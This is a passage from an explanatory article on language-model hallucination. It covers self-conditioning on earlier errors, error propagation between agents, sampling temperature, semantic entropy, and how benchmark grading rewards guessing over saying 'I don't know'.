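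Sinha and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory task by reading annotated failures of AI agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. They based these estimates on descriptions of what went wrong, such as an agent repeating a failed search, and nobody reran the tasks with the early mistakes removed.

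### A wrong value carried forward

A mistake can also persist without causing new ones. A model that has placed Milan in Spain in a travel guide might go on to write that people there pay Spanish taxes, which follows from the false premise. Self-conditioning would instead make the model more likely to get unrelated facts wrong, such as the age of the cathedral.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026), a follow-up to the running-sum study, tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, on a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers, copy a code and flag any code it had already seen. In 20 runs, the counter was right on all 8,000 lines, but errors in flagging repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

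Some of that rise came from harder records, since a code from 300 steps earlier can reappear only late in a run. As the runs went on, the model did not miss more repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier. But it flagged new codes as repeats more often, once in the first half of the runs and 39 times in the second.

Serval then changed one counter value in the model's earlier output to 10 above the true number. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong value and never corrected it. When each new record came with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to that count within two steps in every run.

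Adding a block of unrelated prose and codes before each record also made the counter fail in all 20 runs, but hardly changed the error rate for sums and codes. In a further 200-step test with the same disruption, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder, in 19 with neutral text as long as the reminder, and in none with an exact reminder at every step.

A single reminder just after the first error was much less reliable. Serval tested this in 15 runs. The counter never recovered in five of them, recovered and stayed right in four, and recovered only for a time in five. In the remaining run, the error came too late to judge. Serval's software supplied the true count, so the experiment shows only that a model can use a correct value it is given. It also covers only one small model and a very simple counter.

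### Three-turn conversations with citations

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured errors in more realistic conversations. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model reads the conversation and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

Outside programming, the tested model must cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge looks up the source, reads its full text where possible, and counts the claim as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or does not support the claim, even if the claim is true. On about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 97% of the time about references and 88% about their content. In programming, a response counts as a hallucination if it uses a package or function that does not exist.

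Across the models tested, hallucination rates rose from turn to turn on law, research and medicine, but fell on programming. Averaged over these four subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 60.0% of cases without web search and 30.2% with it. The rates for GPT-5.2 with thinking were 53.8% and 38.2%.

Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models conditioning on their own earlier mistakes. As evidence, they counted how many false references from the first turn of research conversations came up again later. Across the seven models in this count, 137 of 1,860 did (about 7%), with rates ranging from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20.5% for GPT-5.2. Since most did not recur, repetition probably explains only part of the rise.

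Earlier errors could still have caused new ones. To test this, Fan and colleagues would have had to replace the first answers with correct ones, as in the running-sum experiment. The questions also change from turn to turn. According to Fan and colleagues, programming conversations start with a broad request to build something and narrow to a single function, which leaves the model less to invent. Follow-up questions about a court case may instead ask for details that fewer sources mention. The effect of earlier errors therefore can't be separated from that of harder questions using the turn-by-turn rates alone.

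### False premises from someone else

A falsehood in the context may also come from a user, a document or another model. *PHRBENCH* (2026) tests this with 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Each question has one version with true background information and several with a single false statement added, such as a misreported condition or a claim that contradicts a scientific rule. Across 18 models, the false statement lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average compared with the true background.

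| Model | Accuracy, true background | Accuracy, false background | Relative loss | Responses that correct the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 16% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.2% | 44.2% | 15% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.2% | 47.4% | 19% | 39.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.5% | 48.4% | 16% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6% | 44.7% | 27% | 3.7% |

Stronger models lose more points, so *PHRBENCH* concludes that they are more vulnerable, but they also have more correct answers to lose. The relative loss is about the same for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, while in Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 it increases with size.

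For 11 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of responses both corrected the false premise and reached the right answer, and the highest rate for any model was 24.9%. Models could also answer correctly without correcting the premise. Many responses bypassed it, and GPT-5.2 answered 44.7% of the questions correctly although it seldom corrected anything. Its responses averaged only about 45 tokens, which leaves little room to point out a mistake.

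These results provide little evidence about self-conditioning. A model may accept a false premise because it treats the user's information as part of the question, as a student would in an exam. In the running-sum task and Serval's ledger, by contrast, the planted errors appeared as the model's own earlier replies. Both kinds of falsehood make a wrong answer more likely, but a remedy for one may not work for the other. For example, training a model to check users' claims might not make it check its own previous total.

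### Running out of facts

Later statements can be less accurate even if the earlier ones were all true. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) considers three reasons why longer responses may be less accurate. Errors may spread, a long context may be harder to use, or the model may use up the facts it is most sure of and turn to less certain ones. The paper calls this last reason facts exhaustion.

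In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) tested what older models do when asked for more correct answers than exist. They wrote 95 questions with at most 15 correct answers each and prompted models to list 25. One prompt asked for 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. With greedy decoding, Pythia-12B almost always gave correct answers first, then made some up, and finally repeated earlier items. The researchers compared the sequences with random orderings for every model and dataset they tested, and chance could not explain the pattern.

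The experiment forced errors, since no model can name 25 colours correctly. But models still made errors when the prompt left out the number 25. In this version, the average number of repeated items fell from 16.4 in the smallest Pythia model to 9.7 in the largest, while the number of invented items rose from 2.9 to 6.2. After running out of correct answers, larger models were more likely to invent new items than to repeat earlier ones, compared with smaller models. Further training and instruction tuning generally had the same effect, although the largest Llama 3 chat model often stopped early instead.

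Ivgi and colleagues see fabrication and repetition as alternative responses to a lack of knowledge. As a text grows longer and new inventions become harder to produce, a model moves from fabrication back to repetition. The count of false statements can therefore stop rising without the model becoming more accurate, because it has started to repeat itself. Repetition is at least easier for a user to notice than fabrication.

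### Level error rates and repairs

Reasoning models can keep their error rate very low over long tasks. In another test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many values a model could add in a single reply while giving the right total at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters could add no more than six. With it, Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432 and GPT-5 could add 2,176. Under the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one error in about 9,750 steps. The true error rate could be higher, because the test checked only the final total and the model may have corrected some errors along the way.

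Outside checks can repair errors that a model would pass on. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) set up four AI agents that worked in sequence to produce financial reports. The first took figures from company filings, the second calculated changes, the third wrote the text and the fourth reviewed it. Only the first had access to the filings. The researchers altered 346 figures after the first step, for example raising a company's costs from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. Without outside checks, 60.7% of the false figures remained in the final reports. A program that compared figures with the true values reduced this to 16.2% when it ran at every handoff, but only to 58.4% when it ran once at the end.

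The comparison overstates the importance of timing, because the check at the end could flag errors but had no later agent to correct them. A separate measurement is better evidence for checking early. GPT-4o, judging the text without the filings, detected 72.0% of the false figures right after the first step and 50.9% in the finished report, after later agents had built calculations and explanations around them.

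Errors therefore compound when later steps use a wrong value, or when a model that answers without reasoning sees a record of its own mistakes. The error rate can stay level if the model works out each step from reliable information, as the thinking models did with the dictionary in their prompt. Even then, each added claim makes it more likely that the text contains an error somewhere. To correct an error, the model needs to receive correct information, preferably more than once and before other statements build on the error.

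The results for thinking may not carry over to facts that a model must recall. A model can recalculate a sum from the dictionary, but if it does not know which country a village is in, it cannot check its earlier answer by reasoning again.

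## How much does sampling temperature matter?

Even when a model gives the right answer the highest probability, random sampling may output a different one. People therefore often recommend a temperature of zero (greedy decoding) for factual questions. Whether this reduces hallucinations depends on where the right answer ranks among the candidates and how far its probability is from theirs.

### Three kinds of question

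Suppose that each possible answer is a single token. For a well-known fact, the right answer has a score of 4 and three wrong answers have a score of 1 each. For a birthday the model has never seen, all 365 dates have the same score. For a misremembered fact, a wrong answer scores 3 and the right one scores 2. These are the chances of a right answer:

| Question | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 |
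|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact | 100% | 99% | 87% | 71% |
| Unknown birthday | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Misremembered fact | 0% | 12% | 27% | 34% |

A higher temperature causes more errors on the well-known fact. It makes no difference to the birthday, because the possible answers have equal scores, and dividing equal scores by any number leaves them equal. On the misremembered fact, it makes the right answer a little more likely, but never more likely than the wrong one.

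At temperature zero, the model also gives the same wrong answer about the misremembered fact every time, so a user who asks again may mistake the consistency for confirmation.

Temperature can change many of a model's answers without changing its average accuracy, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. For example, if a test has two well-known facts for every misremembered one, a model gets 67% right at both temperature 0 and temperature 1.

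### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Real vocabularies contain far more than four candidates. Suppose 100,000 wrong tokens each have a score 15 lower than the right one. The right token has a probability of 97% at temperature 1, but only 18% at 1.5. Each wrong token is still very unlikely at 1.5, but their combined probability is 82%.

Two common methods remove this tail before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. With *k* = 20, the right token in the example has a probability of 99.9% even at temperature 1.5. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, so it keeps more tokens when the probabilities are more spread out. Neither method helps if the most probable answer is wrong.

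Nucleus sampling can still select a false name or date from the tokens it keeps. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) compared nucleus sampling with greedy decoding in models that had only been pre-trained. The models continued short factual statements, and a program counted the names, dates and other entities that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. In the largest model, with 530 billion parameters, 20.9% of entities were missing from the article with greedy decoding and 33.3% with nucleus sampling at *p* = 0.9.

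But greedy decoding made the text much more repetitive. After a sentence about lung cancer, the model repeated the same estimate of the number of new patients until it ran out of space. With nucleus sampling, it generated a claim that oxygen masks were among the more popular treatments. Greedy decoding may have had a lower error rate partly because its repetitive text made few different claims.

Lee and colleagues proposed a compromise called factual-nucleus sampling. They hypothesised that randomness does more factual harm late in a sentence than at its start. A sentence can open in many ways without being false, but after "Milan is a city in" only a few continuations are true. Their method therefore lowers *p* with each token and resets it at the next sentence:

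$$p_t = \max(\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{t-1})$$

Here *t* is the token's position in the sentence, *λ* sets how fast the threshold falls and *ω* is its minimum. With *p* = 0.9, *λ* = 0.9 and *ω* = 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.3 from the twelfth on. The method, combined with further training on factual text, reduced the share of unsupported entities in the largest model from 33.3% to 14.5%. This figure does not separate the effects of sampling and training.

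Later methods adapt the threshold to the model's uncertainty instead of the position in the sentence. *REAL Sampling* (2024) lowers the threshold where a small additional model predicts that a hallucination is likely. The pattern of results was similar whether the evaluation covered one generated sentence or three.

### Questions answered from memory

The clearest evidence that temperature matters for closed-book questions is in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* by Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), who tested five models, including GPT-4o-mini and small Llama and Qwen models, at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. For each model and each of three datasets, they selected 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly at temperature zero, then sampled ten answers at each temperature. Accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, and the two Llama models lost more than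 60% of their accuracy in some cases.

Fastowski and colleagues selected only questions that greedy decoding gets right, so their design can detect correct answers becoming wrong but not wrong answers becoming correct. It excludes every fact that greedy decoding gets wrong, where a higher temperature might have helped. The results therefore show how fragile correct answers are, but not how temperature affects a model's overall accuracy. The range tested also extends well above the temperatures that most services use.

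Numbers and places usually stayed correct at higher temperatures more often than people's names did. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that this is because names take more tokens, which gives sampling more chances to pick a wrong one. If a name has three tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, it writes the whole name correctly about 73% of the time.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,094 closed-book questions about obscure details on which published sources disagree, chosen without regard to whether a model could answer them. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. A response counts as complete recall if it gives every documented answer and no wrong one. It counts as failed recall if it gives no documented answer or includes a wrong one, so admitting ignorance also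 counts as failure.

| Model | Complete recall, temperature 0 | Complete recall, temperature 1 | Failed recall, temperature 0 | Failed recall, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.8% | 16.0% | 26.7% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.9% | 20.7% | 22.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% | 22.7% | 23.0% | 24.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.3% | 11.8% | 30.4% | 29.5% |

Complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point in every model, and no change was statistically significant. The significance test checks whether gains and losses balance, so the models may still have answered many individual questions differently. Complete recall is also an unusual measure, since an answer that confidently gives one date and omits the other does not count. Failed recall, which is closer to hallucination, was slightly higher at temperature 1 in three of the four models.

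Temperature had just as little effect on long answers with citations. Fan and colleagues tested two models without web search on HalluHard, the benchmark of three-turn conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 60.0% of cases at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1. GLM-4.7 hallucinated in 77.1% of cases at 0, 77.2% at 0.6 and 77.5% at 1. Rates varied more within individual subject areas. On legal questions, GLM-4.7's rate fell from 67.7% to 64.6% and then rose to 69.4%, which looks more like noise than a trend.

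### Questions about supplied documents

When the prompt contains the answer, the model has to find it instead of recalling it. The largest study of temperature in this setting is Roig (2026), *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, which processed 172 billion tokens. A program generated the documents from a database, so the correct response to every question was known. Some questions asked about people or details that were not in the documents, and any specific answer to these counted as a fabrication. Roig tested 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs per setting.

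Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware (60%). The lowest fabrication rate came at one of the three higher temperatures in 48 of the 90 combinations (53%). Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models.

The second count does not support such a strong conclusion, because it compares three higher temperatures with zero. If temperature made no difference, one of the higher settings would have the lowest fabrication rate about 75% of the time by chance, and zero would have it about 25% of the time. Zero had the lowest rate in 47% of combinations. The results show that zero is often not the best setting for avoiding fabrication, but not that raising the temperature generally helps.

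With the shortest documents, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was only about 2 percentage points. Even at temperature zero, the same Qwen3 model had fabrication rates of 21.6% and 24.0% on two servers with the same type of hardware. The choice of model mattered far more, since models' lowest fabrication rates with the shortest documents ranged from 1.2% to 78.3%.

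Temperature 0 had a clearer drawback with very long documents. Some models began to repeat themselves and never finished their answers, which is a failure for the user but not a hallucination. With documents of 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14.1% of responses at temperature 0 and 2.1% at temperature 1. Greedy decoding stays in a loop as long as the most probable next token continues it, whereas random sampling can pick a different token and leave the loop.

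Smaller studies also found no consistent effect. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) used GPT-4.1-nano to rewrite personal documents and detected 62 errors at temperature 0 and 45 at temperature 1. But with a full set of safeguards, the count rose from 3 to 6. The number of errors varied so much between documents that neither change is good evidence of an effect.

### Why the measured effects are small

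Cancellation between known and misremembered facts is one possible explanation. Another is that current models give their preferred answer nearly all of the probability, which leaves the random draw little to change. The arithmetic is simple if a model's probabilities are accurate, meaning that answers to which it gives 60% are right 60% of the time. Greedy decoding is then right with a probability equal to that of the top answer. Sampling at temperature 1 is right only when the answer it draws is also the true one:

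$$P_{\text{greedy}} = \max_i p_i, \qquad P_{\text{sample}} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

If two answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, greedy decoding is right 60% of the time and sampling is right 52% of the time. At 99% and 1%, the figures are 99% and 98%. A sharper distribution therefore makes temperature matter less, even if the model's confidence is misplaced.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning may produce this sharpness, but the evidence is indirect. Lee and colleagues' models were only pre-trained, and at every size the share of unsupported entities was 12 to 15 points higher with nucleus sampling than with greedy decoding. But the models were writing open-ended continuations, where many different sentences are possible, so the task alone could explain much of the gap.

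In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026) offer another hint. They gave four older models medical questions with supporting text and varied the temperature from 0 to 1. Scores stayed stable in the three instruction-tuned models and changed only in Falcon-7B, the baseline. Falcon-7B was also the weakest of the four, so its instability may have another cause. A direct test would compare the same model's probabilities before and after post-training.

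Some services leave users little choice of temperature. In early 2026, Fan and colleagues reported that users could not change it in the GPT models they tested. They also quoted Google's advice to keep Gemini 3 at the default temperature of 1.0, because lower values could cause loops or worsen performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. This advice fits Roig's finding that greedy decoding makes endless repetition more common.

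### What disagreement between answers reveals

Unlike greedy decoding, random sampling can show how uncertain a model is when the same question is repeated. If a model gives ten different dates for a person's birthday in ten attempts, it probably has not learned the date. Ten identical answers indicate that the model at least assigns that date a high probability.

Semantic entropy turns this idea into a number. The software samples *N* answers and groups those with the same meaning, so that "Italy" and "It is in Italy" count as one answer. If group *k* contains *n*ₖ of the answers, the entropy is

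$$H = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\ln\frac{n_k}{N}$$

Ten different birthdays give an entropy of 2.30, the highest possible for ten answers. Nine answers of "Italy" and one of "Spain" give 0.33, and ten identical answers give 0. High entropy is a reason to check the answer or decline the question, but it does not identify the right answer. For the misremembered fact, about seven in ten answers sampled at temperature 1 would be wrong, so a majority vote would usually pick the wrong answer.

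The method also misses errors the model makes consistently. Suppose fine-tuning has raised the score of "Greece" for Milan to 8, while "Italy" has a score of 2. At temperature 1, there is about a 98% chance that all ten answers will be "Greece". The entropy will then be zero, as it would be for a fact the model knows well.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) report in *From Tokens to Semantics* that such errors are common. They tested four models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, on seven sets of tasks, usually with ten answers per question at temperature 1. Among the questions on which a model hallucinated, the share where all the answers fell into one group ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts. The models often repeated themselves even with random sampling, which supports the idea that their distributions are sharp.

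Some of this agreement may come from the way Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers. They used a second model to turn each answer into a vector, and counted answers with similar enough vectors as having the same meaning. Two summaries that differ in only one figure can easily end up in the same group. On the financial summaries from GPT-5.4, ordinary semantic entropy was no better than chance at separating hallucinations from correct answers. A version that measured degrees of similarity instead of forming groups picked up differences that the grouping had hidden, and scored hallucinations higher than correct answers in 75% of comparisons.

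Token probabilities can reveal some of the remaining errors. When all answers fell into one group, these probabilities usually showed more uncertainty for hallucinations than for correct answers. But 21% to 56% of those hallucinations, depending on the task, looked more certain than a typical correct answer. Neither signal helps much when a model repeats a falsehood with high confidence.

Answers can also disagree without any of them being wrong. One question was how many people sit on a criminal jury, and 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable answers because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

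Raising the temperature to produce more disagreement does not reliably improve detection either. Pawar and colleagues trained classifiers on both signals and tried temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. On the ambiguous questions, detection worked best at 0.5 and was no better than chance at 1.2, but on questions that required combining several facts, it worked best at 1.2. Even at the higher temperatures, all the answers to a question that combined several facts fell into one group 79% of the time, compared with 89% at the lower temperatures.

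## Why do tests and grading schemes reward guessing?

A model that gives ten different birthdays for the same person could say "I don't know" instead. Many chat models still guess, even after training meant to reduce hallucinations. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. They argue that pre-training leaves a model with false answers to some questions, and that most tests then give a better score to a model that guesses than to one that admits ignorance. The article builds on their 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

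### Errors that pre-training leaves behind

Kalai and colleagues prove that a pre-trained model can generate false statements even if its training text contains none. The proof links writing valid text to the easier task of judging whether a given text is valid.

Take a set of plausible texts, some valid (*V*) and the rest errors (*E*). In the judging task, half of the examples are valid texts drawn from the training distribution and half are random errors. A language model can perform this task if it accepts every text to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Its error rate when writing then satisfies

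$$\text{err}_{\text{write}} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and those texts' share of real text. Pre-training tends to make *δ* small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

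Both kinds of misjudgement lead to false statements. If the model wrongly accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*| and will sometimes write it. If it wrongly rejects valid texts, then texts to which it gives low probability make up a noticeable share of real text. A calibrated model gives these texts a total probability about equal to that share. The valid ones are few and each has a low probability, so most of the total goes to errors.

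Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. It rejects every date, so it is wrong on half of the judging task. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 363/364, just below the true rate of 364/365.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate depends on how many of them appear only once in training. Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training examples appear only once, about 20% of further questions will concern birthdays the model has never seen, and a calibrated model will get nearly all of those wrong. With at least 99% probability,

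$$\text{err}_{\text{write}} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where *s* is the share of the *N* training examples whose fact appears only once, and |*E*ᶜ| is the number of wrong answers to question *c* (364 for a birthday). With *s* = 20% and a billion examples, a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18.9% of the time. With a million examples, the guarantee is only 7.7%. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to *s*, so for large *N* the bound cannot be much higher.

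The proof assumes error-free training data, answers that follow no pattern, one way of writing each fact, and questions that resemble the training examples. Kalai and colleagues call the last assumption unrealistic, but they expect more errors when it does not hold. Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem, because a calibrated model learns how often that answer follows a question in the text, which does not depend on what the model itself knows.

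Rarity does not explain every error. Models often invent references, even though books and articles usually appear many times in training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network stores such facts poorly.

The bound also applies only to calibrated models. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it would predict ordinary text very badly. Later training could in principle make a language model more like this program, so it matters how developers grade that training.

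### When a guess pays

Binary grading gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If a model guesses on 3,650 birthdays it doesn't know, it will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and it will rank above a model that declines to answer all of them.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *L* points. Answering beats abstaining only if

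$$p - (1-p)\,L > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Abstaining scores 0 in every row of this table:

| Penalty *L* | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score of an answer that is 60% likely to be right | Average score of a birthday guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | −2.99 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −8.97 |

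A very small penalty can be enough to discourage blind guesses. For a birthday, any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes guessing worse than abstaining, but for a multiple-choice question with four options, the penalty has to exceed a third of a point.

A grader can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) points and a wrong answer earns 0, the model should again answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *t*. Kalai and colleagues therefore call *t* the correctness threshold. Neither method is new. Several Indian entrance exams deduct points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and include the penalty in their instructions.

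### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common binary grading is. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions).

The exception was WildBench, in which another language model grades replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

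Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and not all of them test factual knowledge. Failing to repair software, for example, is a different kind of error from inventing a birthday. But developers advertise their models' scores on these benchmarks. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this does not measure hallucination either, because a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few hallucination tests will have little influence as long as the main tests reward guessing.

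### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's own models show how accuracy can hide a difference in errors. Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. They first gave the models no extra instructions, then told them to always make a best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
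|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without instructions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, gives slightly different figures from an earlier test. In that test, o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong.

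When GPT-5-mini was instructed to guess, the share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only 5.8 points, so about one in eleven of the extra guesses was right. Without the instruction, 43% of its answers were right. The model had therefore abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. But the two models differ in many ways, so comparing them does not show what made GPT-5-mini more cautious.

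### Putting the rules in the question

Choosing a penalty is difficult because the harm of an error depends on the situation. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with an invented weight limit for a lift. They propose an "open rubric", in which each test question includes its own scoring rule. If abstaining earns 75% credit, for example, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. The same model can then guess freely on one question and abstain on another. If the rule is hidden, whether a cautious model outscores a bold one depends on the penalty.

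To test whether such rules would encourage developers to reduce hallucinations, they tried a simple consistency check on four leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood, and if not, the reply became "I don't know". With no scoring rule in the question, the check lowered both right and wrong answers:

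| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

(The shares of wrong answers are calculated from rounded scores, so they may be off by a point.) A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models.

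With the rules in the question, the check improved every model's score:

| Model | No penalty, without check | No penalty, with check | Penalty of 1, without check | Penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The score without a penalty improved partly because the method changed. Abstaining is pointless when wrong answers aren't penalized, so Kalai and colleagues had the model choose the better of its two answers when they differed, instead of declining. The result shows that a second answer can help when the model has to guess, but it isn't evidence that a model can abstain without lowering its accuracy.

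Even a penalty that the question does not mention makes the check worthwhile. When graders deducted a point for each error without saying so, the check raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52. Stating the penalty also lets models adapt to it. Without the check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the one-point penalty was hidden and 0.18 when it was stated, while Grok 4 scored 0.02 and 0.22.

The four models did not adapt enough to the stated penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

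### Do models follow a stated rule?

In all cases but one, the four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Models responded less in other tests. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties of 1 to 100 points for wrong answers. Abstention remained extremely rare, and average scores soon fell below what the models would have earned by always abstaining as the penalties rose. Models may abstain more readily on obscure factual questions than on mathematics problems, which could explain part of the difference from the SimpleQA results.

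*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) suggests that small open models react more to the prompt's wording than to the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 trivia questions, using the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. At a threshold of 75%, abstention averaged 20%. It rose to 91% when Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% reduced abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

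Without the added line, some models answered questions at a high threshold but declined the same questions at a lower one. One model was inconsistent in this or a similar way on up to 40% of the questions. Such choices don't fit any fixed estimate of the model's chance of being correct.

Moon tested whether the models failed because they could not estimate their chances of being right. It showed each model its own answer along with a stated probability that the answer was correct. A model that follows the rule should give an answer that is 70% likely to be right when the threshold is 50%, and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. On a scale where following the rule scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the models averaged 0.04. They therefore failed to apply the rule even when they were given the probability.

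Software can apply the threshold instead. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering under high penalties, but that their scores on Humanity's Last Exam could improve when a program withheld answers whose stated confidence was too low. Moon had mixed results with a similar method. It beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50% when Moon adjusted the confidence estimates using the test questions themselves. But when Moon worked out the adjustment on one set of trivia and applied it to another, the method did worse than the line at 75%.

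These findings show that writing a penalty into the prompt is not a reliable remedy by itself. They are still consistent with the argument about incentives, because training under binary grading does little to teach a model the rule. A high abstention rate is also weak evidence that a model has understood the penalty, since one added line can produce that rate.

### Does grading cause the guessing?

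The arithmetic shows which behaviour earns a higher score, but not why a particular model guesses. OpenAI concedes in its summary that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations". A benchmark affects a model only if its scores influence training or the choice of model to release.

Kalai and colleagues argue that tests and grading schemes encourage models to guess, because developers use scores to choose data, designs and training methods. This is plausible, but they do not document a developer rejecting a more cautious model because its accuracy was lower. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, a more cautious model, even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so the incentive is not always decisive.

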